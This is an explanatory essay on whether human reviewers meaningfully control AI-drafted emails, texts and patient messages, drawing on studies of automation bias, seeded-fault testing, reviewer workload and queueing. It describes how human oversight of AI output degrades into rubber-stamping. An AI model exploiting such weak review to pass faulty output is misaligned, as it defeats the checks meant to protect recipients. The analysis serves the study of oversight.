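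Campaigns have nevertheless kept a person sending the opening text in almost all cases, Wilson told Javaid. They have begun to automate the conversation that follows. Marty Santalucia, whose firm Vector Political sells AI texting, told Javaid that 5 to 10% of people respond. At that rate, a volunteer with a batch of 750 would press "send" 750 times and then hold perhaps 40 to 75 conversations, which would require nearly all of the volunteer's judgement. Josh Justice, who runs the peer-to-peer company Peerly, objects that handing these conversations to AI "defeats the purpose of what everybody started out doing", even with a disclaimer.

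### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer has real control over a message only if they can tell when it should not go out and can act on that. The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?*, a blog post about AI in university services, proposes much the same test. In its example, a staff member sees an AI-written summary of a student's enquiry, with buttons to approve, edit or refer. The process diagram shows a human decision, but the staff member may not be able to see what the summary left out.

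To pass the test, a reviewer needs the authority to stop the message, the information to judge it, the competence to use that information, enough time, and the freedom to refuse without penalty. The texting volunteers had only some of these.

The volunteers had a little authority. They could decline to press "send" and, if the Alliance's description was right, change the wording. But the campaign decided whom to contact and what to ask them for, and it could give the same names to the next volunteer. A salesperson who can delete a draft but can't take the recipient off the list is in a similar position, because the software may write to the recipient again next week.

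The volunteers saw only a name and a script, so they could not tell whether the voter had agreed to receive texts, had died, or was a different person with the same name. Reviewers of AI-generated outreach need more information because the claims in the drafts vary. If a draft congratulates someone on a promotion, the reviewer needs to see where the software found this, preferably beside the sentence that mentions it.

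The volunteers were probably competent enough for the script itself, since any adult can recognise an offensive political message. It is less clear that they were competent enough for the conversations about medical hardship, and few could have judged whether a text needed consent. A reviewer of AI drafts also has to know how language models fail. Someone who checks only the grammar will pass an invented customer testimonial, because language models rarely make grammatical mistakes.

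The Sanders campaign's opening appeal to undecided voters was at least 26 words long, which takes about six seconds to read at an ordinary pace. At the advertised maximum sending rate, a volunteer would have had 1.2 seconds per message. This did not matter much, because volunteers sent the same script to each voter and only had to read it once. AI drafts differ from one message to the next, so a reviewer has to read each one.

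The volunteers did best on the last condition, because they weren't paid by the text and could stop if they disliked the work. Paid reviewers often have a quota and a manager who asks why they are behind. Software can also make rejecting a draft harder than approving it. The University of Kent post describes a system in which approval takes one click, but rejection takes several steps or a written explanation. If the explanation takes a minute and approval takes a second, a reviewer with 200 drafts will find reasons to think most of them are fine.

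Having plenty of one condition doesn't make up for lacking another. Ten minutes with a draft doesn't help a reviewer much if they can't see its sources, and a reviewer who spots every fault still won't stop any of them if they're afraid to hold up the queue.

In peer-to-peer texting, sending messages without reading them did limited harm because the campaign's staff had written one script and could check it properly. Most complaints were about receiving the texts at all. If a campaign sent AI-written texts through the same software at the same pace, a person would still press "send" on every one, but nobody would have read most of them first.

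### Blame, oversight and control

A reviewer who cannot really control the messages may still get the blame for them. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human can take the moral and legal blame for a failure, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

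Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. At Three Mile Island, operators believed a valve had closed because of a control panel light that showed only whether the command to close had been sent, not the valve's position. On flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who were used to supervising it had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. The operators and pilots made mistakes, but Elish argues that public accounts focused more on those mistakes than on the design that had made them likely.

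This could happen with HubSpot's sales emails. The software chooses the recipient, gathers the facts and writes the text, and the email goes out under the salesperson's name. If it contains an invented statistic, the employer can truthfully say that the salesperson approved it. Elish studied a few accidents closely, so the cases cannot show how often this happens. They do suggest asking whether a reviewer had the means to prevent the fault whenever a company names that reviewer as responsible.

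Ben Green reaches a harsher conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used in government. He found two flaws. First, the available evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies expect of them, such as reliably spotting an algorithm's bad recommendations. Second, the promise of oversight makes it easier to justify using a faulty or controversial algorithm, because an agency can answer any objection by pointing to the human.

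Green would move the burden from the individual to the institution. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public would have a say before the agency adopted the algorithm.

The first flaw may be less severe in outreach than in the decisions Green studied. A salesperson can sometimes see that an email is wrong, for example if it places the customer's head office in the wrong country, whereas a judge cannot tell from a defendant's reoffending risk score alone that the score is wrong. The second flaw applies to outreach with little change. A company that would never let software send 1,000 unread emails a day might accept that volume once the plan includes a reviewer, without asking whether one person can read that many.

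Both arguments concern what goes wrong when a person is nominally in charge. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven instead try to define control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), written mainly with weapons and self-driving cars in mind, they set two conditions for it.

Meaningful human control over a system has two conditions. The first, called tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. If there is good reason not to send a cheerful sales pitch to someone whose business has just burned down, a system under meaningful control would not send it. The second, called tracing, is that the system's actions must be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and accepts that others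 may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Pressing a button satisfies neither condition by itself. The texting volunteer did not make the system more responsive to facts about the voter, and may have known little about how it worked. The campaign's texting director was a better candidate for the person tracing requires. The account also allows for human control without a person reading every message, provided that the system reliably stops for the right reasons and somebody who understands it is accountable for it.

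The difficulty is deciding which reasons are relevant. An email system that contacts everyone likely to buy, and nobody else, tracks its owner's commercial reasons very well, even though many recipients would rather not hear from it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for *moral* reasons, which ought to include the recipients' interests, but a company applying their test to its own system will be tempted to count only its own interests. Their conditions are also hard to measure, because logs don't record whether a system has responded to a reason.

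### Is weak review better than none?

Defenders of the approve button can argue that it does some good even when nobody reads carefully, because it slows sending, deters abuse and leaves someone accountable.

Having to press the button slows sending, but not by much. Stanley-Becker reported that the Sanders campaign had sent more than 100 million texts and had over 12,000 volunteers. That is about 8,300 texts per volunteer, or just under three hours of work at the advertised 3,000 an hour. At the pace of the California session, it would take nine or ten hours. A popular candidate can easily find that much help. A fraudster who wants to send 100 million texts would have to pay people to do it, and is better off with software that needs no one. The button therefore hinders senders with few willing helpers the most, which is arguably where an obstacle is most useful.

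Deterrence is a better argument for human review. A campaign that gave its volunteers a racist script would have to show it to thousands of people, any of whom could refuse to send it or leak it to a journalist. They wouldn't need to read carefully, because they would see the same words hundreds of times. AI-generated outreach loses most of this protection because each draft is different, and only one person may see it, once, for a second or two. A reviewer might still notice that the drafts as a whole had become more aggressive, but could easily miss a single vile message.

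Accountability depends less on who or what presses "send" than it may seem. The National Consumer Law Center's list of lawsuits over peer-to-peer texts includes cases against the campaigns of Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Beto O'Rourke. People angry about the texts sued the campaign organisations, and could have done the same if a machine had pressed "send". A named reviewer helps the organisation find out afterwards what went wrong. But if the reviewer had no means of catching the fault, naming them gives the organisation someone to blame and does little to help it prevent the next one.

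The main harm of weak review is that people trust it. The University of Kent post warns that staff who must approve hundreds of low-risk items are less likely to look closely, while their involvement reassures everybody else that the system is safe. Managers who believe that somebody reads the drafts may not limit their number or have software check the facts, as they might if they knew that nobody did. Because of the same belief, the law can allow messages to go out without a label telling recipients that an AI wrote them. Weak review is therefore better than none unless it leads people to drop other safeguards, in which case it can be worse.

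### What the logs can show

Review software can record when a reviewer opened a draft, when they acted, what they changed and whether they approved it. An outsider can't tell from these records what the reviewer was thinking, but some patterns are incompatible with careful reading.

The best-known example comes from health insurance. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), Patrick Rucker of The Capitol Forum and Maya Miller and David Armstrong of ProPublica reported on internal records from the American insurer Cigna. Cigna's PxDx software compared the diagnosis on each claim with the tests and procedures the company accepted for it, and flagged mismatches. Company doctors then signed off on the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna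 doctor told the reporters that signing off on 50 denials took about ten seconds.

Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple sorting tool, not AI, that helped it pay doctors faster for common and fairly cheap procedures. It added that the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anybody care. But patients could still receive a bill. If comparing two codes is enough to settle a claim, a doctor's signature adds no medical judgement, and Cigna's defence of its speed implies that the doctors were unnecessary. If some claims did need a doctor's judgement, 1.2 seconds was too little time to exercise it.

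Sending 3,000 texts an hour leaves 1.2 seconds for each, which happens to match Cigna's figure. Cigna's is much better evidence of what people did, because it is an average from the company's records, while the texting figure is an advertised maximum. Cigna's doctors were clicking to approve refusals rather than send messages, so a count of refused claims would have made them look strict. An outreach log needs to record how often reviewers disagreed with the software, whatever the software recommended.

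Time per message is easiest to interpret when it is very short, because nobody can check a 150-word email in two seconds. A long time is weak evidence of careful review, since a draft may stay open while the reviewer is away. An average also obscures differences between drafts. A reviewer who approves 190 drafts in a second each and studies ten for two minutes each averages about seven seconds per draft. A more revealing measure is whether time rises with the length and difficulty of the draft. A reviewer who takes three seconds over both a two-line note and a page about a customer's finances probably isn't reading the page.

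A company can also ruin review time as a measure by setting a target for it. If the software disables the "approve" button for 20 seconds, every logged review will last at least 20 seconds, but some reviewers will spend that time looking at another window.

Edits are better evidence of attention than approval alone, if the log records the kind of edit. Changing "Hi" to "Hello" shows only that the reviewer read the greeting, while removing a claim that the recipient's firm had just opened an office in Leeds shows that the reviewer doubted it and perhaps checked. A lack of edits is harder to interpret, because good drafts don't need them.

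Comparing reviewers can help show whether they are checking drafts or just approving them. Suppose a company assigns drafts at random and gives two reviewers 1,000 each. One corrects or stops 40, and the other 2. The two piles should contain similar numbers of faults, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Either the second reviewer is missing faults or the first is objecting to sound drafts, and a manager can find out which by reading the 40. Without random assignment, the comparison is much less informative, because the first reviewer may handle the difficult customers. If both reviewers correct or stop only 2, they may be equally careful or equally inattentive.

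### Why a refusal rate is ambiguous

Many organisations would probably like to quote a single figure, the share of drafts that reviewers refuse. Here "refuse" covers both stopping a draft and correcting a fault in it. If reviewers never refuse a sound draft, then:

refusal rate = fault rate × catch rate

The log records the number on the left but neither number on the right, and many pairs would fit. Suppose reviewers refuse 1% of 10,000 drafts.

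| Fault rate | Catch rate | Faulty drafts | Refused | Escaped faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2% | 50% | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 5% | 20% | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| 10% | 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

The first row describes a good AI with perfect reviewers, while in the last row 900 people receive a faulty message. A company that knows only its refusal rate cannot tell which row describes its own situation, and will naturally prefer to believe it is the first.

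Changes in the refusal rate over time are just as ambiguous. If the rate falls from 3% to 1% after six months, the drafts may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped reading them. The second would be an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it.

False alarms, in which a reviewer refuses a sound draft, make the refusal rate harder to interpret. A reviewer who reads nothing and rejects every hundredth draft to look diligent also has a refusal rate of 1%. The company can correct for this by having a second person read the 100 refused drafts and counting only those with a real fault. This takes much less work than finding the faults the reviewer missed among the 9,900 approved drafts.

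### Measuring the catch rate with seeded faults

A seeded fault is a known error that an organisation places in the review queue to see whether the reviewer catches it. Airport security software does this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and recording whether the screener reports them. In outreach, a tester could take a sound draft and insert a funding round that never happened, or swap in the details of another person with the same name. The software must block the seeded draft from being sent, even if the reviewer approves it.

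Suppose the company with the 1% refusal rate seeds 100 faults and its reviewers catch 20, a catch rate of about 20%. Dividing the refusal rate by the catch rate gives a fault rate of about 5%. This puts the company in the third row of the table, with about 400 escaped faults in every 10,000 drafts. The 1% excludes seeded drafts and false alarms.

The estimate is rough because 20 catches in 100 is consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from 13 to 29%, which implies a fault rate between about 3.5 and 7.5%. It is still precise enough to show that the reviewers don't catch everything. A team that reviews 50 drafts a week would need months to seed 100 faults without filling its queue with fakes, while a company that sends thousands a day could do it in a week or two.

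A catch rate measured with seeded faults is reliable only if those faults are about as hard to catch as real ones. Testers tend to invent obvious errors, such as a wrong company name in the first line, and reviewers who catch all of those may still miss a plausible but false compliment in the third paragraph. The company would then overestimate its catch rate. Testers can reduce this problem by copying faults that recipients have complained about and reporting a separate catch rate for each kind. Even then, the test will omit faults that nobody has noticed.

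If the company disciplines reviewers for every seeded fault they miss, they have a reason to refuse any slightly unusual draft, or to warn each other about what the seeded faults look like. They have less reason to game the test if the company tells them that the queue contains these faults and uses the results to decide how many drafts each person should get.

A missed seed also does not show why the reviewer missed it. They may not have read the draft, may have read it without the information needed to see the problem, or may have seen the problem and approved it anyway because they were behind on their quota. A two-second approval in the log suggests that nobody read the draft. To tell the other two explanations apart, somebody has to ask the reviewer, who will need some confidence that an honest answer won't be held against them.

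## How many messages can one person review?

A person who spends six hours a day on review can read about 570 emails of 150 words, or read and fact-check about 100. An organisation can work out in advance how many people it needs:

reviewers needed = messages per day × (reading time + checking time) ÷ review time per person per day

Reading time is the time it takes to read the draft once. Checking time is the time it takes to compare its claims with another source, such as a customer record or a news article.

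### A worked example

Reading speed is the best-measured factor in how many messages one person can review. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants in total and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Most adults fall between 175 and 300.

Suppose a company's AI system drafts 10,000 emails a day, each 150 words long, that checking the facts in one email takes three minutes, and that a reviewer can manage six hours of review a day. Reading alone would take about 105 hours a day, and checking would add another 500.

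| What reviewers do with each email | Hours a day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Read it | 105 | 18 |
| Read it and check for one minute | 272 | 46 |
| Read it and check for three minutes | 605 | 101 |

A smaller sender has the same problem. At HubSpot's limit of 1,000 agent emails a day, reading each email and checking it for three minutes would take 11 people.

Reviewers may read more slowly than the average suggests, because they are looking for mistakes. Brysbaert describes an old reading test, the Minnesota test, in which students had to find a word that didn't fit the paragraph. Students averaged 154 words a minute in 1928 and 130 in 1978. The text was fairly difficult, so the comparison with sales emails is loose, but at 130 words a minute the company would need 33 people just to read its drafts.

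Reading speed also limits how fast anyone can review messages. Research that Brysbaert cites found that people cannot read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding. At that speed a 150-word email takes nine seconds, so someone who approves it in three seconds hasn't read it.

Checking is most of the work, and the time it takes is much less certain than reading time. *HoT* (2025), a paper on highlighting the facts behind an AI's answer, found that participants took about 62 seconds on average to judge whether an answer was right without highlights, and about 47 with them. The highlights also tended to make people trust wrong answers. Participants had at most two minutes, and the question contained the relevant facts. A salesperson checking a message may have to look for the facts. A doctor reviewing a reply to a patient has the record to hand, but may need much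 longer than three minutes to decide whether the advice is safe.

### The faults that still go out

Review reduces the number of faulty messages without necessarily bringing it close to zero:

escaped faults = messages × fault rate × (1 − catch rate)

If 2% of the 10,000 emails are faulty and reviewers catch one in three, they correct or stop about 67 of the 200 faulty emails, and the other 133 go out. Both rates are assumptions, but experiments with doctors suggest that a catch rate this low is plausible.

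The company could spend longer on each email, but the returns diminish. A common assumption in models of searching is that a reviewer finds the same share of the remaining faults in each additional minute. If a reviewer catches a third of the faults in the first three minutes, they will catch a third of the remainder in the next three.

| Checking time per email | Reviewers needed | Escaped faults a day |
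|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 101 | 133 |
| 6 minutes | 185 | 89 |
| 9 minutes | 268 | 59 |

A better AI system would help more, unless the company uses it to send more messages. Suppose the fault rate falls tenfold, to 0.2%, and the company increases its volume tenfold, to 100,000 emails a day. At the same catch rate, 133 faulty emails still go out each day. The company would also need 1,009 reviewers to give each draft the same time as before. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a paper on institutions that receive more AI-generated material than they can review, gives a similar example in which applications to an agency triple, its error rate halves, and harmful approvals rise by half.

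One can object that each recipient is now ten times less likely to get a faulty email, and that the other 90,000 messages may do some good. This objection is fair if the messages are useful and the faults are mild. It is weaker for unsolicited email, which many of the additional recipients would rather not get, and weaker still if a single fault can put someone in hospital.

Assuming a fixed catch rate also favors the company, because better drafts make checking look like a waste of time. In the original example, reviewers check for 500 hours and catch 67 faults, or one every seven and a half hours. At a fault rate of 0.2%, they would catch one every 75 hours.

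Whether the three-minute check is worth doing depends on the damage a fault does. In *Counting the Bandages*, an analysis of how to measure the time AI saves, Lijo (2026) proposes a "break-even defect cost", which is the time saved divided by the number of extra faults let through. Skipping the check saves 30,000 minutes a day and lets through about 67 more faults, so it is worthwhile if putting each one right takes less than about 450 minutes. A sales manager could easily decide that an invented compliment falls below that threshold, but a clinic shouldn't decide the same about a reply that fails to mention the emergency department. The result also changes if the sender ignores the burden on the recipient.

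Lijo then models a reviewer who weighs all these factors correctly. In one example, finding a fault takes five minutes of looking on average, repairing it takes ten, and a fault that escapes does as much harm as losing 600 minutes. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are faulty. Above that level, the ideal reviewer checks less as the drafts improve, and the share of messages sent with a fault stays at about 0.85%. A better AI therefore makes the work faster but the messages no more reliable, until the drafts are so good that the reviewer stops checking.

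That result depends on the reviewer knowing the fault rate. A reviewer who thinks the drafts are better than they are will check too little. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer checking figures in AI-written briefs. When told that the drafting system made a tenth as many errors as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The experiment involved no people, so it is only weak evidence of how a salesperson would behave.

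### When drafts pile up

Suppose the company employs 50 reviewers instead of 101. If they work as carefully as planned, they review just under 5,000 emails a day, and the backlog grows by just over 5,000. By the end of a five-day week, about 25,000 drafts are waiting.

*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models people reviewing AI drafts as a queue. If tasks arrive at random, the average wait grows without limit once work comes in as fast as the team can handle it. Waits rise steeply before that point because they are proportional to u ÷ (1 − u), where u is the share of the team's capacity in use. Going from 90% to 95% roughly doubles the wait if nothing else changes. A team of 101 therefore has almost no spare capacity. If one reviewer is ill, about 80 drafts go unreviewed that day.

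The company can hire, send less or review faster. Hiring means paying for 51 more reviewers, and it works only until volume grows again. Naito calculates that if the review workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff's capacity postpones overload by 2.6 years.

Naito writes about institutions such as patent offices and scientific journals, which can't easily control how much other people submit. A company sending sales emails decides how many drafts its software produces, so it largely controls its backlog, except for replies to people who write in. But sending half as many emails probably means fewer sales.

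Reviewing faster has no downside for the company that day. The 50 reviewers can clear all 10,000 drafts if they spend 1 minute 48 seconds on each instead of 3 minutes 38 seconds. Five reviewers can do it if they spend just under 11 seconds on each. Either way, the backlog disappears and the company has 10,000 approvals on record. Naito similarly describes overloaded institutions that keep approving things and look normal from outside.

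Bartolucci and Vivo show that checking less can be a rational response to a long queue, because every minute spent on one draft delays all the others. In their model, the reviewer glances at a draft, estimates the chance that it contains an error, and checks it only if that chance exceeds a threshold:

threshold = cost of reviewer time ÷ (effectiveness of checking × cost of an escaped error)

As the queue gets longer, reviewer time becomes scarcer, and a draft needs a higher risk of error to be worth checking. In one illustration with invented numbers, risky drafts become more common and this threshold rises from about 11% to 33%. The reviewer then passes some drafts unchecked even though they have nearly a one in three chance of being wrong. This assumes that the reviewer can judge the risk at a glance, which is hard when the error is a false but plausible compliment in an otherwise good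 email.

Evidence from patent offices suggests that people become more lenient when they have less time. Each time American patent examiners are promoted, they get roughly 10 to 15% fewer hours per application, according to Wasserman's written answers to a Senate committee, *Responses to Questions for the Record*. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through these promotions. The examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were of below-average quality. Promoted examiners also have more experience, but that alone is unlikely to explain why they would grant worse patents. People who review emails would probably also become more lenient with less time, though the size of the effect won't carry over, because examiners spend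 hours on an application and an email check might take three minutes.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that this pressure affects AI-generated work in general, because the cost of producing the work falls faster than the cost of verifying it. This gives firms a reason to use the work unverified instead of slowing down to check it. In outreach, for example, software can draft another 10,000 emails for very little money, but checking them takes another 605 hours.

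### When AI drafting saves no time

AI drafting saves a reviewer time only if:

reading + checking + editing + expected repairs < writing the message by hand

The last item on the left is the chance that an error gets past the reviewer, multiplied by the time needed to deal with it. Bartolucci and Vivo include this item because such an error often comes back to the same team as a complaint or a correction.

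Suppose a salesperson can write a 150-word email in five minutes. Reading and checking an AI draft takes 3 minutes 38 seconds, which leaves 82 of those 300 seconds for editing. Even if every draft appeared instantly and needed no edits, the salesperson would work only about 1.4 times as fast. If checking took six minutes, writing the email would be quicker. But a salesperson who approves each draft after three seconds appears to work 100 times as fast.

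The five-minute figure is also an assumption. In *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), a study of AI suggestions for email replies on phones, participants spent a median of 6.9 minutes on each email task, including time to give feedback.

Lijo illustrates the problem with two imaginary analysts who use AI to write a brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. The first checks the draft against company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The second likes the draft and finishes in six minutes. The second analyst saves 28 more minutes but leaves the two wrong figures for somebody else to deal with.

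OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on professional tasks that took experts 404 minutes on average. GPT-5 produced its versions about 90 times as fast. But experts needed an average of 109 minutes to review each version, and had to do the task themselves if it wasn't good enough. Counting the time for review and rework, GPT-5 made the work only 1.12 times as fast. With the older GPT-4o, the experts would have been slower than without AI.

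Those models are now dated. Experts had preferred GPT-5's version to a human expert's 39% of the time. A later *GDPval* update put the best model at roughly 74%, counting ties. If review still takes 109 minutes, a 74% rate would make the work about 1.8 times as fast. Lijo calculates that at GPT-5's drafting speed, even a model that never failed could not exceed 3.6 times, because someone still has to review everything. GDPval's tasks are far longer than a sales email, so these ratios don't carry over directly, but the same limit applies because faster drafting doesn't shorten the review.

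This reasoning fails when finding something out takes much longer than confirming it. A salesperson might need 20 minutes to discover that a potential customer is about to replace its payroll system, but only 30 seconds to confirm it by opening the AI's source. If the software links each claim to a source, a reviewer can check thoroughly and still keep most of the time saved. Links help much less with omissions, because the reviewer must repeat some of the research to find out what the draft left out.

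The comparison with writing by hand also fails when nobody would have written the message otherwise. Microsoft, for example, aims its sales agent at leads that its customers' sellers have no time for. Such an email is worth sending only if it brings in more than its review costs. Assuming a wage of $30 an hour, 3 minutes 38 seconds of review costs about $1.80. That is trivial for a hospital contacting patients about a serious test result, but quite possibly too much for a cold email that hardly anyone answers.

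Finally, time spent editing can be worthwhile because it can improve the message. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied a tool that drafts cover letters for people bidding for work on Freelancer.com. Workers sent most of the AI-written letters with little or no change, even though the cheapest plan with the tool allowed only 100 bids a month. But a given worker's bids were more likely to win a job offer when the worker spent longer editing them. An increase of one standard deviation in editing time was associated with a rise of 0.29 percentage points in the offer rate, about two-thirds of the average rate for AI-assisted bids. Editing may not have caused all of the difference, because workers may have spent longer on the jobs that suited them best.

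## How well do people catch errors in AI drafts?

Doctors caught about one faulty draft in three in the experiment closest to this question, which Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. There seems to be no equivalent for sales emails or fundraising letters, so the evidence has to come from doctors, one experiment on ordinary email, and people checking things other than messages.

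### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary for clinicians, describes a study in which 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington each handled 18 patient messages. Each message came with an AI-drafted reply that the physician could edit before "sending" it, and four of the drafts contained errors.

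Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors in four AI drafts. One misspelt the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with clear signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill without prompt treatment.

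The average physician missed about two-thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one of the 20 physicians caught all four. Each fault was missed by at least 13 physicians, and 15 missed the ketoacidosis. Afterwards, 15 agreed that the drafts were safe to use, and 18 said they trusted the AI's performance.

Seven to nine of the physicians (35 to 45%) sent the faulty drafts unedited. At least 13 missed each fault, so at least four must have edited the draft without fixing the fault, and they would have looked attentive in a log of edits.

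Twenty physicians is a small sample. If 5 of 20 catch a fault, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 47%. The four planted faults also don't cover every kind of error in AI drafts. The physicians may have taken less care than they would at work, because no patient could be harmed in a simulation, or more care, because they knew researchers would look at their answers.

The experiment also had no group working without AI, so it can't show how many physicians would have overlooked the blood clot when writing their own reply. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a different simulation that did have a baseline, in which 223 healthcare professionals made diagnoses. Wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy below that baseline. So at least some of the misses in Biro's experiment were probably due to the drafts, not just to tired or hurried doctors.

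### How a draft changes the answer

A person who edits a draft starts from someone else's idea of what the message should contain. This leads to an error psychologists call anchoring, in which people start from the first figure or text they see and adjust it too little.

An early study of AI-drafted replies, *The effect of using a large language model to respond* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), shows how strongly a draft can influence the person editing it. Six radiation oncologists took part in 2023. GPT-4, then a leading language model, wrote 100 fictional cases of cancer patients with questions about their symptoms, and an oncologist edited the cases for realism. The six doctors first wrote their own replies, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they found them fit to send.

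The doctors also rated the risk of sending each draft unedited. In 11 of 156 ratings (7.1%), they judged that the draft could cause severe harm, and in one (0.6%) that it could cause death. Most of the dangerous drafts had the medical facts right but were wrong about how urgent the problem was.

The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169, and the edited drafts 160. The edited replies covered much the same subjects as the drafts, with more education and self-care advice than the doctors had given on their own. The drafts were less likely than the doctors' own replies to tell patients to come in for an examination. Doctors who wrote without drafts hardly agreed on what to tell a patient, scoring 0.10 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. With the drafts, they scored 0.52.

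More agreement between doctors could be an improvement, since patients with the same symptom ought to get similar advice. Chen and colleagues accept this, but suspect that the doctors had partly adopted the model's judgement instead of using the draft to express their own. Two doctors would also agree if both left out an instruction to come in because the draft did.

The closest study to an outreach experiment is *Content-Driven Local Response*, which had 126 people answer nine emails on their phones, three of them without AI. For each email, the participants, but not the AI, got a short briefing with facts to include, such as being unavailable on one of the dates proposed for a school reunion.

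Participants sent 77.8% of the AI's whole-email drafts unedited. They took an average of 2.0 minutes per email with these drafts and 3.2 minutes by hand. A key point from the briefing was missing from 18% of replies written with whole-email drafts and 13% of those written by hand, a difference that could be due to chance. With a tool that suggested answers sentence by sentence, 23% of replies lacked a key point, significantly more than by hand.

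The failures were concentrated among people who let the AI write the whole reply without telling it anything. Of the 83 emails written this way, 49% lacked a key point. The AI could have included that point only by luck, so the participant had to notice that something they had just read was missing from the draft. A salesperson is in the same position if a customer mentioned a budget cut on the phone and nobody recorded it. Reviewers of unsolicited email might do worse than these participants, since they have no questions from the recipient to check the draft against.

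### Why careful people miss faults

Lack of skill explains some of the misses, but automation bias can make skilled people miss errors too. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was a new AI product. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

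More checking doesn't necessarily fix this, because people tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe and give it too much weight, which is called confirmation bias. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested for it in people whose only job was to check an AI's answers. They paid 106 freelancers to work through 48 difficult two-choice questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the freelancers gave their own estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. They knew that the AI was right "most of the time, but not all of the time".

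After their research, the freelancers were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people who found support for any one of the AI's claims took that as support for its conclusion. A reviewer of sales emails could easily do the same, for example by confirming that a company raised money last year and then approving a sentence that gets the amount and the investor wrong.

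The freelancers without further help answered 74% of the questions correctly. GPT-4 answered 75% correctly, so they would have done about as well by accepting all its answers without checking them, and each would have saved about 16 hours. Ten other people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answers got 73% right, and two of them scored higher than all 106 freelancers.

Good prose may make errors in AI drafts harder to catch. Clumsy grammar used to warn readers that a writer had been careless, but an AI draft can read well and still contain careless mistakes. In the email experiment, replies written with AI had about half as many spelling and grammar errors per character, but they were no less likely to omit a key point. It is less certain whether fluent text also seems truer to reviewers. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern that the studies it found had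 not tested directly.

Some errors are harder to spot than others, even for an alert reader. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people figures for companies' greenhouse gas emissions next to the tables they came from. The researchers presented the figures as extracted by an AI but had written them, including the errors, by hand. People corrected 82% of garbled numbers and about 77% of numbers from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply a rule about which emissions count, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

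Omissions are even harder to catch because nothing on the screen is wrong, but experiments rarely measure how often people miss them. For example, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) acknowledges that its design covers only cases where people follow wrong advice.

*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an AI system to count errors in 1,570 drafts of real messages. The 132 drafts that clinicians used averaged 0.27 errors each, compared with 0.69 in the ones they discarded, so the clinicians filtered out many bad drafts, including some with the wrong patient's name or data. But failures to send the patient for more urgent care were 1.1 percentage points more common in the drafts they used. That difference amounts to one or two messages out of 132, so it is consistent with the idea that clinicians miss omissions but doesn't prove it.

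### How long vigilance lasts

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured attention with computer code instead of messages. Thirty-six people who knew Python each completed six tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the other two, it had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the checks. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

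Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers how sure they are will not identify the faulty drafts. Time was a better guide. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. When they fixed the defect, they also spent more of their time not typing, presumably because they were reading or thinking, so a reviewer who pauses may be reviewing carefully.

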